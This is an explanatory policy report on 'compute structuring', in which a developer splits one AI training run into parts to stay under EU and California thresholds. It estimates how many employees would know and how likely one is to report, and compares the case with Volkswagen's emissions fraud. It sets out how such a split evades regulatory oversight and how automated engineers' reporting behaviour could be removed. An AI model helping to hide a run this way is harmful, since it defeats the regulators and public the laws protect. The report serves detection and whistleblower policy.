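# How many employees would know of a split AI training run, and what protects those who report it

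## What is a split training run, and what does it mean to know about one?

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. The developer starts with a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, feeds it text or other data, and after each batch nudges the parameters so that the network predicts the data slightly better. The run's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Legislators in the European Union and California have set compute thresholds, levels of training compute above which developers must do extra safety work and tell the authorities or the public about it.

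A company could try to avoid the duties by dividing one large run into parts that each look small. Its staff would have to carry out the parts, so some employees could become witnesses. "Knowing about" a split run can mean several different things, and what employees could tell a regulator depends on how much of the whole they understood.

### Counting the operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two ways to estimate training compute. One works from the hardware:

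C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed in operations per second, and U the share of that speed they actually reach. The other works from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The 6 covers a forward pass, in which the network makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

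The thresholds are far above that. The Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip, of which training uses about half. At that rate, 10^25 operations take roughly 5.6 million chip-hours. Reaching 10^26 takes 56 million, or 20,000 chips running for almost four months, so nobody would do it by accident.

The count is still an estimate. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so two competent engineers can honestly disagree about whether a run near a threshold has crossed it.

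### Why laws use compute at all

Legislators would presumably prefer to regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but a model can't be tested before it exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that compute is the best available stand-in. More compute has generally meant a more capable model, the developer can estimate the amount before training starts, and outsiders can in principle check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so the regulatory burden falls on companies with a lot of money.

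They acknowledge the weaknesses of a training threshold. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, and some newer models get much of their performance from computation at the time of use, which the threshold doesn't count. They also thought the EU's threshold of 10^25 was too low and recommended 10^26. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* of the AI Act still had 10^25 on 27 July 2026, although the Commission has the power to change the threshold.

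### What each threshold triggers

In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as a model with "systemic risk" unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training begins. Companies must allocate chips in advance for training on this scale, so the Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before the main run starts, and to keep monitoring it if the first estimate is below the threshold. The notification must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it.

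The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the further duties of testing the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft. All of this applies to companies that place the model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes.

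California's threshold is ten times higher. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (full statute archived online in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model of this size and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

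Most of the requirements apply to large frontier developers, those whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks (in short, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident). Their transparency reports must summarise their risk assessments. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. Only large frontier developers face penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation.

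SB 53 does not specifically require companies to report compute. Its basic transparency report covers things like the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not the number of operations used in training. A company that hides a run above 10^26 operations would instead break the Californian law by failing to publish required documents or by publishing misleading ones. A company with no other model of that size would appear to fall outside the law, while one that already publishes a framework would leave the hidden model out of its risk summaries and might falsely claim to be following its framework.

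The timing also differs. A company can breach EU law early, two weeks after it knows what the total will be. In California the transparency report is due only at release, so an employee in the middle of the run might not yet be able to show that a report is missing, although a large developer's framework and internal-risk summaries could already be deficient.

### Adding up the parts

Both laws count compute used on a model after its main training run ends. SB 53 counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning (further training, usually on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications the developer makes to an earlier model. The EU's count is broader. The European Commission's text of *Recital 111* includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, and the Commission's guidelines treat everything the developer does to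 a model after the start of the main run as work on the same model. If the developer merges several models into one, the total includes the compute used for all of them. It does not include tests of the finished model or abandoned experiments.

Work by other companies is harder to classify. The Commission normally regards an independent company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This rule does not apply to a company acting on the original developer's behalf, and in a joint project the coordinator will usually be the provider. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, though. SB 53 has no comparable rule for joint projects, so a California court might have to decide who "the developer" was.

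A split training run is one training effort that a company divides across sites, accounts, companies or stages so that no part appears to pass a legal threshold. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) call the practice "compute structuring", after "structuring" in banking, in which a customer breaks a large payment into small ones to stay below a reporting limit.

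Suppose a company divides a run into three parts of 4 × 10^25 operations each. Every part is well under California's line of 10^26. Together they make

3 × (4 × 10^25) = 1.2 × 10^26

which is 20% over it. Notice that the same split achieves nothing in Europe, at least as far as the threshold is concerned: each part on its own is already four times the EU's 10^25. If the company sells the model there, it owes the Commission a notification whichever way it counts, and the only thing left to falsify is the size. To get every part down to the EU's line, it would need at least twelve parts.

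SB 53's definition of a frontier developer includes one that has started training and "intends to use" enough compute to exceed the threshold. On a natural reading, the law covers the company in the example during the first part, when the chips have performed fewer than 4 × 10^25 operations, if the company already intends to carry out the other two parts.

A second company that trains three unrelated models, each with 4 × 10^25 operations, would rent the same chips for the same number of hours and pay the same bills as the first. But it would not cross California's threshold, because only the first company is putting all those operations into a single model.

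### Three kinds of knowledge

A **participant** is anyone who works on part of the run, however much they understand of the whole. A technician who replaces failed chips at one of the three sites is a participant, and so is an engineer who receives a half-trained model, trains it further and passes it on. Both may believe that they are working on a project of 4 × 10^25 operations.

Someone who is **aware of the total** knows enough to see that the parts form one run above the threshold. The person who divides the company's chips among its projects is an obvious candidate. Somebody almost certainly knows this early on, because the run has to be planned. Erben and colleagues estimate that one to three weeks before the main run begins, developers can typically be sure they will cross a threshold.

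Someone who is **aware of the concealment** knows that the company is hiding the run from a regulator or misreporting it to one. This does not require a technical understanding of the run. For example, a lawyer is aware of the concealment if her manager tells her to leave a project out of a filing because the total would bring the company under the law. An engineer who knows the total may still be unaware of the concealment, because he may not know what the legal department told EU regulators.

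When an employee reports to the authorities, knowing about the concealment matters most, because training a very large model is legal. An employee who writes to a regulator that "my employer has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations on one model" has described something a company may do as long as it files the required notification. The regulator may have received that notification months ago without the employee knowing.

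A person who knows the total can close part of this gap without inside help. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and SB 53 requires developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports. If the model is already on sale, its absence from all of these is real but incomplete evidence, because California's internal-risk summaries are confidential, developers may redact what they publish, and an omission can be a mistake. A participant who sees only one part of the run has no reason to check.

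The law also makes some allowance for honest mistakes. SB 53's ban on false statements exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and the 30% margin gives an honest EU developer some room for error near the threshold. A company that had split its run would presumably say it regarded the parts as separate projects, and rebutting that would take someone who heard why the company divided them. An employee still doesn't need proof before speaking, because SB 53 protects certain employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer has broken the law.

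Training across several sites should not, by itself, make anyone suspicious. A company may use two data centres because neither has enough chips or electricity. Erben and colleagues treat the practice as normal, and suggest that a developer's ordinary notification include, among other details, the networking "in case of geo-distributed training". Training in stages is just as normal. They cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model after the initial training. But an instruction to give the regulator a smaller compute total than the one in the company's own planning documents is a reason for suspicion.

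### What an insider can add

Regulators have other ways of checking compute that are better than nothing, such as comparing a hardware estimate with a parameter estimate of the same run. But Erben and colleagues point out that the developer supplies the figures for both, so consistently false figures would pass the check. They also note that the two estimates can differ by a factor of two even when the developer is honest. The company in the example understates its total by a factor of three, which is not far outside that range.

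Regulators could also ask cloud companies, which rent out chips and keep records of their use. Those records show the most computing a customer could have put into training, but not how much went into any one model. They are even less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. Seferis and Fist are more optimistic and conclude that detecting split runs is probably feasible. But they assume that cloud companies report large jobs to each other or to a central body, which so far happens only in part. They also acknowledge that cloud companies do not collect their customers' code or data.

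The regulator may well be able to show that a customer used 22 million chip-hours in each of three places, but the invoices would be the same whether the customer trained three lawful models or one hidden one. An insider may know that the parts belong together and, in the best case, why the company separated them. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend protected channels for whistleblowers at both developers and cloud companies, as a check on false declarations and undeclared runs. California's legislature seems to have seen the same difficulty. SB 53 instructs the state's Department of Technology to consider, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model falls under the law.

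## How many people would have to know?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many people would know about a split training run. The closest work is on how governments could check each other's compliance with a future AI treaty. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that large AI projects typically involve hundreds of people who might report a violation. They don't estimate how many of these people would understand what they had seen. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled secret AI projects, but *Additional research for Plan A*, a post about that work, discusses their size in chips and adds that the group's members had differing intuitions.

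The number has to be estimated role by role, and most of the inputs are guesses. For a company that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations in three parts, a reasonable central guess is about 290 participants. Perhaps 55 people would know the total number of operations, and about a dozen would know about the concealment. The ranges are very wide, and the last guess could easily be wrong by a factor of four in either direction.

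### What contributor lists count

The best public evidence on team size is the list of contributors in a model's technical report. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4 (85 of them core), 529 for Meta's Llama 3 (222 core), and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini (712 core). They warn that each company decides who counts as a contributor and that the definitions are inconsistent, so the gap probably doesn't mean that Google needed more than four times as many people as OpenAI.

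Lists that separate people by job are more useful. The chip company Nvidia publishes some for its Nemotron models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) has 68 names under pretraining data alone (pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training). It has separate headings for architecture, pretraining software, pretraining and infrastructure. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), about a model that handles more than text, has 37 names under core model development and 52 under data. One name is on both lists, so together they cover 88 people.

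Nvidia also credits people who do no research. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) names 12 people in legal and compliance, 15 in project management and 22 in leadership, and has further lists for product and marketing.

An author list overstates how many people knew a run's total number of operations, because a company can credit people whose work didn't require that figure. A marketing manager doesn't need to know it, and neither does someone who removes duplicate web pages from the training data. Readers often can't tell these people apart from the ones who planned the run. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), for example, has a long alphabetical list without roles. It mixes the engineers with one person the Nano report lists under legal and compliance, one under marketing and several under project management.

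Adding up lists by job creates a different problem, double counting. Six of the 68 people under pretraining data also appear among the product or leadership staff of the Nano report. Five of the 52 under data in the Omni report appear in the Nano report under legal, project management, product or leadership. The overlap is also relevant to a count of witnesses, because a person who works on the data and also manages the project sees more of the run than someone who does only one of those jobs.

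The same lists leave out many people who took part. OpenAI's GPT-4 report thanks Microsoft Azure, the cloud service that supplied the infrastructure, and Baker and colleagues infer that Azure's staff are not among the 287 names. They add that contributor lists probably omit people who build and maintain data centres, employees of suppliers, and product staff at the developer itself. Many of these people are contractors, whose legal position differs from that of employees. But *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) describes contractors, like employees, as likely to notice many AI risks before any auditor or regulator does.

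### How small can a team be?

The hundreds of names in the credits are partly a choice, because some small teams train fairly large models. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a language model with 72 billion parameters that a team of nine authors trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using other people's chips. The authors expected each outside group, or "peer", to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and peers could join over the internet and leave whenever they liked. By the formula 6 × P × D, the run took

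6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23

operations. This is about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and less than a two-hundredth of California's, so it is weak evidence about a run of 10^26.

The number of witnesses is also higher than nine, even here, because every peer had somebody who set up the chips and kept them running. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), the report on a model whose developers spread its reinforcement learning across volunteers' machines, thanks 18 contributors of compute, many of them under pseudonyms. Baker and colleagues expect that even somebody who trained a forbidden model on a huge network of consumer devices would probably need many accomplices.

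Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining at OpenAI, has made a similarly low guess. In a video discussion about training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI published in April 2025, chief executive Sam Altman asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4, and Paino guessed five to ten people.

His guess deserves some weight, since few people are better placed to make it. But he was talking about repeating a model that OpenAI had already built, with software and methods that many colleagues had improved in the meantime. He was presumably not counting the people who run the data centres, pay for the chips or write to regulators. Five to ten is a plausible minimum for the researchers and engineers, but it is little guide to how many a company would need to train its largest model yet, when nobody has a proven method to copy.

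### Several sites look normal

Most participants in a split run would not find it odd that the run used several sites, because leading laboratories have openly trained models that way. In the standard method of training, all the chips exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections and used to mean putting the chips in one place. Google's first report on Gemini, in 2023, described training the largest version across several data centres. OpenAI said when it launched GPT-4.5 that it had pretrained the model in multiple data centres at once.

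Researchers are also reducing the bandwidth needed to train a model across distant sites. In the newsletter *Import AI 398*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) describes a Google DeepMind method for training across distant data centres that uses about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The method is published research, which doesn't show that DeepMind trains its products this way. In the Covenant-72B run, each peer trained alone for 30 steps and then sent the others an update compressed by a factor of more than 146. This let the peers train the model over ordinary internet connections.

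Because multi-site training is so ordinary, engineers who train one model at three sites would normally know that it is one model.

### What each job reveals

Pretraining researchers choose the size of the model, the data and the length of the run, so they are the most likely to know the total compute without being told. They also set the learning rate, which controls how far each batch of data moves the parameters. They typically raise it at the start and then lower it along a curve that ends when training ends, so they need to know the planned length in advance. When fewer peers took part in the Covenant-72B run than planned, the researchers needed a longer schedule to reach their target number of tokens, so they held the learning rate flat for 13,500 steps. Anyone who can see the schedule, the batch size and the size of the model can work out the total compute with simple arithmetic.

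Even employees who see only a progress screen may be able to estimate a run's compute if they know the number of chips, because that number and the run's length are most of what the hardware estimate requires. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on OpenAI's discussion, quotes a staff member who remembers watching the expected finish on the team's "status tracker" move from two years away to "something tangible".

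Many people on the research side would still not know. Nvidia's report lists 68 people under pretraining data, many of whom presumably only collected, filtered or generated text.

Distributed-systems engineers write the software that divides the work among the chips and puts the results back together. Their work reveals something slightly different, namely which machines belong to the same run. In Covenant-72B, the software on each peer took the updates from all R contributing peers in a round and averaged them:

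Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) / R

An engineer who maintains this step can look up R. She also knows that each peer processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 393,216 tokens, in a training step. For a model with 72 billion parameters, that takes about 1.7 × 10^17 operations. She can multiply this by R and by the number of steps to get the total operations. At that batch size, the whole run needed about 2.8 million such steps, shared among the peers.

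If a company trains a model in three stages, the engineer working on the second may not know that it is part of a longer training run. His manager could have described the partly trained model he received as a finished one from another project.

People who run data centres mostly see electricity, heat, network traffic and broken parts. Baker and colleagues note that measurements such as power draw may be enough to distinguish AI development from serving customers. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about three months to complete one part of a split run, if that part took 4 × 10^25 operations. The operations staff would almost certainly notice such a long, steady load, but they would rarely know which model it was for. The network engineers who link the sites know a bit more, since they can see that the sites exchange a lot of data.

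Amazon's cloud business has around 100,000 employees, according to Baker and colleagues, but only those who manage or support the customer's account matter here. That might be thirty people for a very large customer and none for a developer that owns its data centres. These staff know how many chips the customer rents from their company and for how long, but they probably won't see what it rents from a competitor.

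Procurement and finance staff see what the company spends. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, each part of the run costs about $45 million and the whole run about $135 million. A clerk who pays one invoice learns very little from it, but the person who drew up the budget had to be told what the $135 million was for, and was presumably told it was for one model. Baker and colleagues also say that companies can forge financial records, but that this is harder when the people who keep them might report it.

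Safety evaluators test the model for dangerous abilities. They may not need to know how much compute was used to train it, and a company can give them access to the model without its training records. But they know the model exists. An evaluator who tested a model in March and helps write her employer's next internal-risk summary for California would notice if the model were missing from it, though the company may or may not have a good reason for leaving it out.

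Few lawyers and policy staff draft filings, but they work closest to the concealment. How much they would learn depends on the law. For the EU notification, an engineer has to supply a compute number and a lawyer has to report it. If the number is false, at least one of them is likely to know or wonder. California requires no such number. A lawyer there would instead have to judge whether the three parts are one model, which she can only do by asking someone what the parts are for.

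Baker and colleagues list legal, finance and procurement staff as likely witnesses only when a developer hides the data centre itself. For an undeclared run in a known data centre, they list researchers and engineers, the officials who order or coordinate the violation, cluster managers, and any specialists who defeat technical monitoring. But they were considering a treaty between states. A company that has to publish frameworks and file reports under its own name needs its legal department's help much earlier.

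Executives approve the budget and the filings, and project managers keep the schedule. Many of them would know the total, because they divide the company's chips among its projects. Baker and colleagues' category of people who would know about a violation ranges from senior executives and advisory bodies to lower-level managers.

### The count

Each cell below gives a low, a central and a high figure. "Sourced" means the central figure is a count of names in one of Nvidia's reports, and the low and high figures are assumed. "Assumed" means all three are guesses. None of Nvidia's models was trained in a split run, so even the sourced figures only show how many people a company credited for similar work.

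| Role | Participants | Aware of the total | Aware of the concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researchers, including data | 5 / 68 / 150 (sourced) | 3 / 20 / 80 (assumed) | 0 / 2 / 20 (assumed) |
| Distributed-systems engineers | 4 / 25 / 80 (assumed) | 2 / 8 / 40 (assumed) | 0 / 1 / 10 (assumed) |
| Data-centre and network staff | 15 / 90 / 300 (assumed) | 0 / 2 / 15 (assumed) | 0 / 0 / 2 (assumed) |
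| Cloud-provider staff | 0 / 30 / 150 (assumed) | 0 / 1 / 10 (assumed) | 0 / 0 / 2 (assumed) |
| Procurement and finance | 3 / 12 / 40 (assumed) | 1 / 4 / 15 (assumed) | 0 / 1 / 5 (assumed) |
| Safety evaluators | 2 / 15 / 50 (assumed) | 0 / 4 / 25 (assumed) | 0 / 1 / 10 (assumed) |
| Legal and policy staff | 2 / 12 / 25 (sourced) | 1 / 4 / 15 (assumed) | 1 / 3 / 10 (assumed) |
| Executives and project managers | 6 / 37 / 60 (sourced) | 3 / 12 / 40 (assumed) | 2 / 4 / 15 (assumed) |
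| Total | 37 / 289 / 855 (assumed) | 10 / 55 / 240 (assumed) | 3 / 12 / 74 (assumed) |

The participants column is the most reliable, and a few comparisons suggest that it is at least the right order of magnitude. The low case has nine researchers and engineers, which is within the range of Paino's guess, and *Covenant-72B* has nine authors. The central case has 93, not far from GPT-4's 85 core contributors, and the high case has 230, close to Llama 3's 222 core contributors. No comparable figures exist for data-centre and cloud staff, who make up two-fifths of the central total.

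Adding up eight low figures would usually give a total that is too low, since the true numbers are unlikely to all be that low. The error is probably smaller here because the figures tend to be low together or high together. A company that tells its engineers little is likely to tell its evaluators and finance staff little too.

The total number of employees who would know depends almost entirely on how many of the 68 pretraining researchers realize they are training one model. The central case assumes that the company presents the three parts as separate projects and that only the 20 researchers who plan the training realize they are one. If all 68 know, as they usually would in an ordinary multi-site run, the total rises from 55 to 103.

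AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* discusses the secret development of AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task, which is a broader subject than a split training run. It predicts that only a few teams in an internal silo, plus leadership and security staff, would know what the latest systems could do, and that only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether those systems were trustworthy. This is roughly in line with the central case, but it is an opinion about future companies that isn't based on a headcount. People who know what a model can do also may not know how much compute went into it.

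The concealment column is the weakest part of the table. No source gives a comparable count, and the column rests on the thin reasoning that someone has to decide to misreport the run, someone has to prepare the filing or decide not to make one, and a few of the people who supply the facts will notice the difference. In the central case, at least 43 of the 55 people who know the total would be unaware that the company was hiding anything.

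These people could be useful to an investigator, and so could participants who know neither thing. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors interview employees and let them check the parts of their employer's declarations that concern their own work. Suppose a company has declared that its second project was a new model trained from scratch. An engineer on that project who knows he started from a half-trained model can contradict this, even though he never suspected a split run and doesn't know the total. Such interviews could turn a good part of the 289 into witnesses. But Baker and colleagues concede that a company might divide up knowledge so thoroughly, and choose such loyal staff, that everyone who could contradict the declaration would lie.

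The table covers only the time of the run, and the number of people who know would probably grow afterward. RAND researchers who studied how AI companies protect their algorithmic ideas point out that such ideas exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A compute total is much easier to pass on than an algorithm because it is a single number. People who change jobs take what they know with them, and their replacements read the old documents. If the model stays on sale for two years, a new lawyer may be the first person to compare those documents with the filings.

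Past cases give some reason to consider mid-level employees as well as executives. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), over 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and roughly 80% of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Many of the people in the table who know the total would belong to one of these two groups, though these figures don't show how likely any of them is to speak.

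### What automation changes

AI systems now do part of the work that used to require many researchers and engineers. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that Claude, supervised by people, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic measured both figures itself, and it used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%.

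Neither figure measures the number of people involved. A company whose engineers write only a fifth of the code may keep all of them and attempt more work, which would leave the number of witnesses unchanged. Or it may give each engineer a larger part of the run to supervise, so fewer people would each understand more of it.

But the minimum team is probably shrinking. Baker and colleagues expect automation to make staff-based checks less effective for this reason. The AI Futures Project predicts that advanced AI will let secret research go ahead with fewer people than Google needed for Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, or Maven, an image analysis project for the Pentagon. Both projects leaked in 2018.

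By a rough estimate, if AI systems replaced half of the pretraining researchers and distributed-systems engineers in the table's central case, participants would fall from 289 to about 243, people aware of the total from 55 to 41, and people aware of the concealment from 12 to 10 or 11. If both jobs disappeared completely, the three numbers would be 196, 27 and 9. Awareness of the total would halve, while awareness of the concealment would fall by only a quarter, because most of the people who know about it are managers, lawyers and others who deal with the filings.

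AI could also take over some of their work, especially drafting. But Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain even if AI systems do all the engineering: leaders, those who build and maintain data centres, and those who oversee how the company uses its AI. In the table, leaders are the largest group aware of the concealment. The data-centre staff, who are the largest group of participants, know almost nothing.

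Automation might also add a new kind of witness. Baker and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A company could remove that behaviour or never train it in, but somebody would have to do this or order it, and that person would know that the company had something to hide.

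## How likely is it that one of them would speak?

Suppose that N people know about a hidden run, that each has the same probability p of reporting it in a given year, and that none of them pays attention to what the others do. One person stays silent with probability 1 − p, so all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one report during the year is then

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

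The values of p in this table are only illustrative.

| Yearly probability per person | N = 10 | N = 50 | N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 26% |
| p = 1% | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| p = 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.99% |

The three values of N are close to the central guesses in the headcount, which were about a dozen people aware of the concealment, 55 aware of the total and 290 participants. A split run would be easier to keep secret than the right-hand column suggests, because most of the 290 participants know nothing they could report. Most of the 55 also have no reason to think that anyone is breaking the law. If nobody asks the staff any questions, the left-hand column is the relevant one. For an even chance of a report within a year, p would have to be about 5.6% with twelve people, or about 1.25% with 55.

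The chance also grows with time. If the same N people know for t years, the exponent becomes N × t. With 50 people and a p of 1%, the chance of a report is 39% within one year, 63% within two and 78% within three.

### Why colleagues don't decide independently

The formula assumes that each employee decides independently whether to speak. But colleagues have the same managers, own shares in the same company and worry about the same lawyers. If the company persuades its staff that the threshold is pointless bureaucracy, p falls for all of them at once.

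A large headcount is less reassuring than the simple formula suggests if willingness to report varies between companies. Suppose that nobody would ever report at half of all companies, and that each person at the other half has a p of 2%. The average p is still 1%. With 10 people, the chance of a report barely changes (9% instead of 10%). With 50 people, it falls from 39% to 32%. With 300 people, it falls from 95% to 50%, and more witnesses cannot raise it above that, because nobody at half of the companies would report.

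Each person may also wait for somebody else to go first. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Say everyone who knows gains v if anybody reports, but only the person who reports pays the cost c. In the symmetric equilibrium nobody can do better by switching between reporting and waiting, which requires the probability that no one else reports to equal c/v. The probability that nobody reports at all is then

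(c/v)^(N/(N − 1))

If the person who reports loses half as much as each person gains from a report, the model predicts a report 75% of the time with two people, 54% with ten and 51% with fifty. Extra witnesses therefore make a report less likely. I wouldn't take the numbers literally, since employees don't calculate this way. In a well-compartmentalised project, a person may also believe that she is the only one who knows, and so wouldn't wait for someone else to report.

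Treating p as a fixed number is also a simplification. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses what the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a "defectible" conspiracy, in which members lose little by defecting and gain a lot. An employer can lower p by threatening employees, and a legislature can raise it by protecting or paying those who report.

### Grimes's model of how secrets leak

The best-known attempt to estimate p from real cases comes from an unlikely place. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that faked moon landings or a suppressed cure for cancer would have come to light long ago. He assumed that leaks are rare, independent events, that they can be deliberate or accidental, and that a single one is enough to end the secret. With a constant number of conspirators, his equations are

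φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

where φ is the expected number of leaks per year and L is the chance that the secret is out after t years. When p × N is small, this gives almost the same answer as the simple formula. For huge groups it behaves oddly. Because φ can never exceed 1, even a secret shared by a million people has at most a 63% chance of leaking in its first year, and needs at least three years to reach 95%. This is presumably why Grimes's estimates for conspiracies of several hundred thousand people all fall between 3.1 and 3.7 years. The problem hardly affects groups as small as the ones in the headcount.

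Grimes took p from three secrets that insiders exposed. One was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin had become available. The third was the use of unsound forensic methods at the FBI's laboratory. He assumed that by the time of exposure the chance of a leak had reached at least one half, which gives a minimum for p:

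p > 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N)

| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Minimum p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

For his predictions he used the lowest value, about four in a million. At that rate, roughly 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure. Even at his highest value, the chance that any of twelve people would leak in a year is only 0.3%, so a split run's own staff would be very unlikely to expose it.

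But Grimes deliberately set these numbers too low, to make the conspiracy theories as plausible as possible. For PRISM, he counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency, although he thought far fewer of them knew about the program, and a larger N produces a smaller p. In the FBI case, he notes that only 28 agents worked on the microscopic hair comparisons at the centre of the scandal. Using 28 instead of 500 in his formula raises p to about 0.44%, and the yearly chance that at least one of the twelve people leaks to about 5%.

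Hagen (2022) makes the most thorough criticism, in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*. All three of Grimes's cases are secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. Using only exposed secrets makes p too high, while counting whole institutions makes it too low, and we have no good way to tell which error is bigger. Grimes acknowledges the possible bias but thinks his other assumptions more than make up for it. Hagen also objects that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their work in medical journals, which is unusual for a secret.

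Hagen also makes a more useful point, taken from the philosopher M Dentith, that none of the three people who exposed these secrets was a conspirator. Frederic Whitehurst, for instance, had taken no part in the misconduct he exposed at the FBI laboratory. Hagen replies on Grimes's behalf that all three were still insiders in a broader sense, because their work put them in a position to find out. In a split run, the person who reports could similarly be an evaluator or a newly hired lawyer who wasn't among the original dozen but comes across a document that reveals the split.

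A leak also wouldn't necessarily end the secret. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. Even if a leak does end the secret, a company that hid the run until the model had been on sale for two years may already have most of what it wanted.

There was a mathematical problem too. Commenters on the journal's website, in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), called the equations flawed and the input values unsupportable. In the original paper, the chance that a secret had already leaked could go down as the conspirators died, which makes no sense. Grimes fixed this about five weeks later, in a correction (2016), by adding up the leak rate over time:

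L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt)

Grimes's main conclusions still held after the correction, because they assumed a constant number of conspirators. The corrected equation suits a split run better, since the number of people who know probably grows as staff come and go. But it doesn't account for shared loyalties. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, in which Grimes restated the model in 2021, still assumes that conspirators act independently.

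### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's emissions fraud resembles a split run in that engineers carried out the work and other staff certified to a regulator that the product met the rules. The company's software detected the standard driving pattern of an American emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company admitted this in a statement of facts attached to the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*.

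The deception lasted from about May 2006 to November 2015. The statement doesn't give the number of people who knew, but it describes six supervisors, the engineers who worked under them, and employees of a Berlin engineering company half-owned by Volkswagen. Company sources told *Der Spiegel* that at least 30 people were involved, according to Fortune (2015). The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* described much wider knowledge. It reported that the software was an "open secret" in the engine development department, where many managers and staff who dealt with emissions knew about it or had helped to develop it, according to Carrier Management (2016).

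Some of these people did speak up, but only to their bosses. In the autumn of 2006, engineers took their objections to a head of engine development, who decided to go ahead and told the people at the meeting, in effect, not to get caught. In 2011 an insider reportedly alerted a senior manager outside the department, who apparently did nothing, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *VW diesel cheating an 'open secret' within company, report alleges* (2016). In July 2012, engineers who suspected that the software was causing hardware failures explained it to two more supervisors, who each told them to destroy the document they had used to explain it. Employees raised concerns again about a plan to detect tests by checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, but a supervisor approved it in April 2013.

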